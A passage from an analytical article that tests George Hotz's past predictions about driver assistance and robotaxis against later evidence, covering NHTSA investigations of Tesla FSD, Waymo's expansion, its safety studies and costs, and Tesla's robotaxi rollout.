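The estimate comes from NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which describes an investigation into FSD breaking traffic laws. The agency had collected 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. Some of the cars had apparently stopped properly at the light before pulling out. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Other drivers complained that FSD had crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way up a road.

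These incidents differ from the openpilot crashes in how much time an attentive driver has to react. An attentive driver on a clear highway will usually see a stopped vehicle in time to brake. But someone sitting at a red light has no reason to expect the car to set off, and may have only a moment to stop it. NHTSA is asking whether FSD's unexpected moves leave the driver enough time to intervene. If they don't, telling drivers to pay attention is not an adequate safeguard, even when they comply.

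Hotz's rule is that openpilot should do nothing too sudden for the driver to correct. This is easier to follow when the software mostly keeps the car in its lane. Once it can turn across traffic, even a gentle movement at the wrong moment can be dangerous.

NHTSA has upgraded a separate investigation after finding more cases of FSD performing badly in poor visibility, according to TechCrunch's *Feds intensify investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software*. In one of the most serious crashes under discussion, a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian at the roadside in bright sunlight in Arizona in 2023, Collision Repair Mag reported.

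### Level 3 cars

A few manufacturers have gone past Level 2 in cars for private drivers, but only in narrow conditions. Honda's 2021 system handled slow expressway traffic in Japan, and Honda leased out only 100 cars with it. In 2023, Mercedes-Benz won approval in Nevada and California for Drive Pilot, which worked in heavy traffic on approved freeways at up to 40 mph.

Low speed makes the problem much easier. At 40 mph an emergency stop takes about 20 metres, a quarter of the distance at 80 mph, and in a jam the cars behind are moving slowly too. If the person does not take over when asked, the car can usually stop in its lane without much danger. The highway version that Hotz hoped for in 2020 is harder. In the five seconds he allowed for the person to respond, a car at 80 mph travels about 180 metres, and the software alone has to handle whatever is on that stretch.

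Mercedes has meanwhile expanded its Level 2 offering. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, tested a supervised system that drives from one address to another and lets the driver nudge it through awkward situations. King called it impressive for a "Level 2++" system, a marketing label that isn't on the SAE scale. The system supports Hotz's view that supervised driving has room to grow as a product, but it also means that comma.ai has to compete with carmakers that can install such systems at the factory.

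### What Hotz forecast about Tesla

Hotz made three forecasts about Tesla that the record can now test, at least in part:

| Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla would add camera-based driver monitoring before it reached Level 5 | Tesla began using its cabin camera to check drivers' attention in 2021 | Correct |
| Tesla would adopt end-to-end models | Tesla moved city driving to an end-to-end model with FSD version 12, which reached owners in early 2024 | Correct |
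| comma.ai would reach Level 5 one to two years after Tesla | Neither company has reached it | Open |

The forecast about monitoring was a good one, because Tesla relied at the time on sensing the driver's hands on the wheel. Tesla later added a camera, but in 2023 Jake Fisher, who ran car testing at Consumer Reports, still said that Autopilot lacked an effective driver monitoring system, according to Motor1.

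According to comma.ai's release notes, its first end-to-end driving models, which did not use lane lines, came out in 2021, about three years before Tesla's end-to-end version 12. At first they controlled only the steering, whereas Tesla's handled city driving as a whole.

The two-year gap is harder to defend when comparing the products. Gastelu reported in October 2020 that Tesla had just given a small group of owners a test version of FSD for city streets. Six years later, comma.ai was still marketing its device mainly for lane centering and adaptive cruise control.

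## Taxis with nobody at the wheel: Waymo and Tesla's robotaxis

People who drive with openpilot or FSD (Supervised) still have to watch the road. A robotaxi, a taxi driven by software, may have nobody on board who could take over. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest American operator. Hotz discussed it at length in his 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, and enough time has passed to check most of the forecasts he made there.

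| What Hotz said in 2019 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo could run without a safety driver in Chandler, Arizona, by 2020 or 2021 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020 | Correct |
| New York City would not follow on that timetable | New York still has no driverless taxis | Correct, though partly for political reasons |
| No company would have the Level 5 fleets promised for 2020 to 2022 | None did | Correct |
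| Tesla would not have a robotaxi fleet by the end of 2019 | Tesla began robotaxi rides in June 2025 | Correct |
| Level 4 is not "a real thing" | Waymo runs a Level 4 service in 15 American cities | Wrong |
| Waymo's split between perception and planning made its task impossible | Waymo has carried the public without drivers since 2020 | Wrong as stated |
| Tesla would win Level 5 | Nobody has reached Level 5, and Waymo leads at Level 4 | Open |

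Hotz was good at betting against other people's timelines but bad at judging which kinds of system could work. He did tell Fridman there was "a decent chance that I'm wrong" and put Waymo at least three years ahead of its competitors. His remark about Level 4 is hard to reconcile with his Chandler forecast, unless he meant that a car confined to one area doesn't count as solving driving. He wanted to build "the AlphaGo of driving", a reference to the program that learned to beat the best human players of the board game Go.

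### Waymo's growth since 2020

In the 2019 interview, the two men described Level 4 as suited to well-defined, fairly empty streets. That fits the Phoenix suburbs where Waymo started, but the company then expanded into much busier places. In June 2024 it began letting anyone in San Francisco hail a driverless car.

By late October 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). On October 14 it had opened its service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app, as it announced in *From the road* (Waymo, 2026). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

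Waymo does not publish the size of its local fleets. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's September estimates of more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Some of the newest cities had only dozens. All of the estimates together come to at least 3,600 cars.

In February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week. By September it gave about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). California has nearly 60 percent of the cars in Bloomberg's estimate. If the cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total would be roughly 600,000 rides a week, though cars in newly opened cities are probably less busy. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga,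 2026) reports that Waymo passed 300 million autonomous miles in October.

New York is a poor test of Hotz's technical judgement. In 2025 the city gave Waymo a six-month permit, but only to test cars with an employee at the wheel. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, blamed opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labor unions for keeping the service out. A new group backed by Waymo began campaigning for self-driving cars in New York State in September 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*). San Francisco is better evidence that the software can handle a dense city, although it has no snow. Waymo opened to the public in Denver only in September 2026, so its record in winter weather is still short.

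### Crashes and school buses

In a study published in 2025, Waymo's researchers compared crashes involving its driverless cars with crashes involving human drivers. The Waymo data covered 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The human data came from police-reported crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. The researchers adjusted the figures for crashes that people never report and for the parts of each city where Waymos drove most.

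The study found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

Only a big error in the human figures would erase differences this large. But the researchers worked for Waymo, and their result doesn't cover freeways. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive person would compare better. Deaths are too rare to support many conclusions yet. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean only three or four over Waymo's 300 million.

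A team of sceptics has since reached a similar result. In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College, led by the former New York traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, reported that Waymos were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles, but they retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious flaws. Their revised version found that Waymos had 62 percent fewer injury crashes and 87 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. Waymo has no driverless service in New York, so the two groups of cars were driving in different cities, and some of the gap may come from differences between their streets.

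Crash rates can also miss dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars could slow or stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, then drive past it. Waymo had told NHTSA that it finished updating the affected cars in November. A year later the agency opened a query into 2,895 Waymos because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Officials will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

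Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a car can illegally pass a school bus without getting a citation.

The query shows how removing the driver also removes a safeguard. An attentive person in a Level 2 car can brake on seeing the stop arm, but in an empty Waymo the software has to respond correctly, and a mistake in shared software can recur across the fleet. NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo that struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

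### The car behind the bush

Hotz's main technical objection was to Waymo's separation of perception from planning. As he described it, perception software turned sensor data into a description of the scene, such as a list of cars and pedestrians and a map of the drivable space, and planning software used that description to decide what to do. He argued that no description written to an engineer's specification could include everything a driver needs.

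Hotz's example was a bush near an intersection. A human driver understands that there may be a car behind it, but a list of visible objects leaves that car out because no sensor has picked it up. Engineers could add hidden areas to the list, but the far side of a house is also hidden and usually doesn't matter, so they would have to estimate how likely each hidden area was to contain a car. Hotz said that if they managed that, he could name ten more examples they had missed.

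Hotz preferred an end-to-end model like openpilot's, whose perception system produced 1,024 numbers that no engineer had assigned a meaning. He thought only this approach would beat human drivers, and he called what Waymo and its rival Cruise were attempting "impossible".

The bush is a good example of how a hand-written description loses information, but Hotz did not show that the car needs all of that information to drive safely. A planner can slow the car near any hidden area at a junction in case another car emerges. The car will sometimes slow down unnecessarily, which is tedious but not dangerous.

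Waymo has since moved much closer to Hotz's design. In a December 2025 blog post, the company described a large "foundation model" at the centre of its system. The model's parts pass learned numbers to one another, and engineers can train them together from end to end. Waymo also kept an explicit description of objects and roads, along with a separate check on the path the model proposes, so it combines two methods that Hotz had presented as alternatives.

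He was wrong that Waymo's approach could not work, since the company was carrying passengers without a driver five years before it described this model, but he was right that learned models would take over more of the driving. Waymo's cars still depend on detailed maps and on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Hotz called lidar a crutch and said "that's not driving" of cars that must know their position to the centimetre.

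### Is Waymo a slower, more expensive Uber?

In 2019 Hotz dismissed Waymo as "a more expensive, slower Uber" that added no value to people's lives. It is still more expensive, but the gap has narrowed. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, sampled fares in San Francisco twice:

| Period | Average Waymo fare | Average Uber fare | Waymo's premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | $20.43 | $15.58 | 31 percent |
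| Late November 2025 to January 1, 2026 | $19.69 | $17.47 | 13 percent |

Waymos were also slower on many longer trips, because the company kept public riders off freeways until November 2025.

But Hotz's argument that sales show whether a product is useful counts against him here. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, many of them to people who could have called a cheaper Uber. According to TBPN Digest, Hotz suggested in June 2025 that riders pay extra to avoid talking to a driver. That may well be true, but privacy is still useful to the riders who pay for it.

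It is unclear whether those fares cover Waymo's costs. Hong reported that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, but the division includes other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unknown. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. Nothing in these accounts yet contradicts Hotz's 2020 forecast that profitable robotaxis were a decade away.

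Empty driving adds to the cost. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California. Human drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft also drive empty, but somewhat less. California's air regulator put their empty share at about 39 percent in 2018.

### Does being first help?

Hotz argued that even if Waymo's technology worked, its lead would not last. When Uber enters a city, it has to attract drivers and riders at the same time. Each group stays because the other is there, so even a rival that takes a smaller cut struggles to lure them away. A robotaxi company buys its cars and only has to attract riders. Hotz compared the business to rental scooters, where anyone with enough money can fill a city with scooters and competition drives prices down.

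Tesla's expansion partly supports Hotz. Tesla runs robotaxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and Waymo's presence in seven of them did not keep it out. But riders seem harder to win than Hotz allowed. In Austin and Atlanta, people hail Waymos through Uber, so Waymo relies there on a customer base that Uber built.

His argument also assumes that a newcomer can buy the technology ready-made, but so far it has been very hard to copy. He expected Waymo to have the technology to itself for at most three years before General Motors' Cruise caught up. Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022, but one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Tesla gave its first public rides without an employee on board in January 2026, more than five years after Waymo. Hotz may still be right about the market once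 several companies can build such cars, but Waymo's lead has already lasted longer than he expected.

### How many people does each car need?

According to TBPN Digest, Hotz estimated in the June 2025 interview that Waymo had more than 1.2 remote workers per car, which would make the service barely better than an Uber with a driver. His evidence was indirect. He said nobody had seen a photograph of Waymo's remote operations center, and that Google would publish one if each worker looked after ten cars. He also cited legal documents that reportedly showed 1.5 to 1.7 people per car at Cruise.

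Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes about 300 employees working 40 hours a week. That is about 0.1 employees per car, a twelfth of Hotz's estimate.

He may have been thinking of a broader group. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 workers per car, but that figure covered all its operations staff. Cruise said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo has not published a total that includes the people who clean, charge, repair and retrieve its cars, but it would be well above 0.1 workers per car.

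Even with 1.2 employees per car, a robotaxi would need less labor than an Uber. A car that works 100 hours a week would need two and a half full-time human drivers, so the robotaxi would use about half as much labor.

Hotz had a better point about remote help in 2019, when he said that a car's safety should not depend on a constant wireless link. Waymo's remote assistants answer questions and suggest what to do, while the software keeps control of the car. On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymos can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but so many requested confirmation that a backlog formed, and cars blocked streets while they waited. Waymo averages one remote worker per 43 cars, which is enough on a normal day but not when hundreds of cars need help at the same time.

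### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. That month Hotz said he wouldn't take a five-minute nap in a Tesla running FSD, according to TBPN Digest. By August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervisors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

In September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The position in late November 2026 was as follows:

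| Place | Vehicles | Employee on board |
|---|---|---|
| Austin and Dallas | Model Y and Cybercab | No |
| Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami | Model Y | No |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Tesla cars with normal controls | Yes, a supervising driver |
| New York City, tests only | Cybercabs fitted with a steering wheel | Yes, in the driver's seat |

The list of cities with passenger service comes from Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, which names only the Bay Area as having supervising drivers. On November 3, IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) had counted seven cities where the robotaxis ran without an employee on board, the same list minus San Antonio.

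Tesla announced on December 2 that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this included supervised driving. Earlier figures suggest it did. James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla's unsupervised total rose from 380,000 miles in late July to just over 1 million by September 3. At that pace it would have reached about 2.5 million by December, so either the service grew very quickly in the autumn or most of the 10 million miles were supervised. Even 10 million miles is only about a thirtieth of Waymo's total.

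There is much less evidence about Tesla's safety. By mid-January 2026 the company had reported 14 crashes involving its Austin robotaxis to NHTSA, nearly all from a period when an employee was on board. It withheld its descriptions of those crashes as confidential, so outsiders could not easily judge who was at fault. We therefore can't judge from this early record how safe the cars are with nobody supervising them.

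Tesla has told California's utilities commission that its ride service there uses human drivers with Level 2 driver assistance. Because a person supervises Tesla's Cybercab tests in New York City, the city's transportation department does not count them as "autonomous" and requires no permit, according to *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026).

A Tesla with a supervising driver in San Francisco is at Level 2, while a similar car with an empty driver's seat in Austin operates at Level 4. The two services also differ in who is liable for a crash, and Tesla had to restrict the Austin cars to a defined area.
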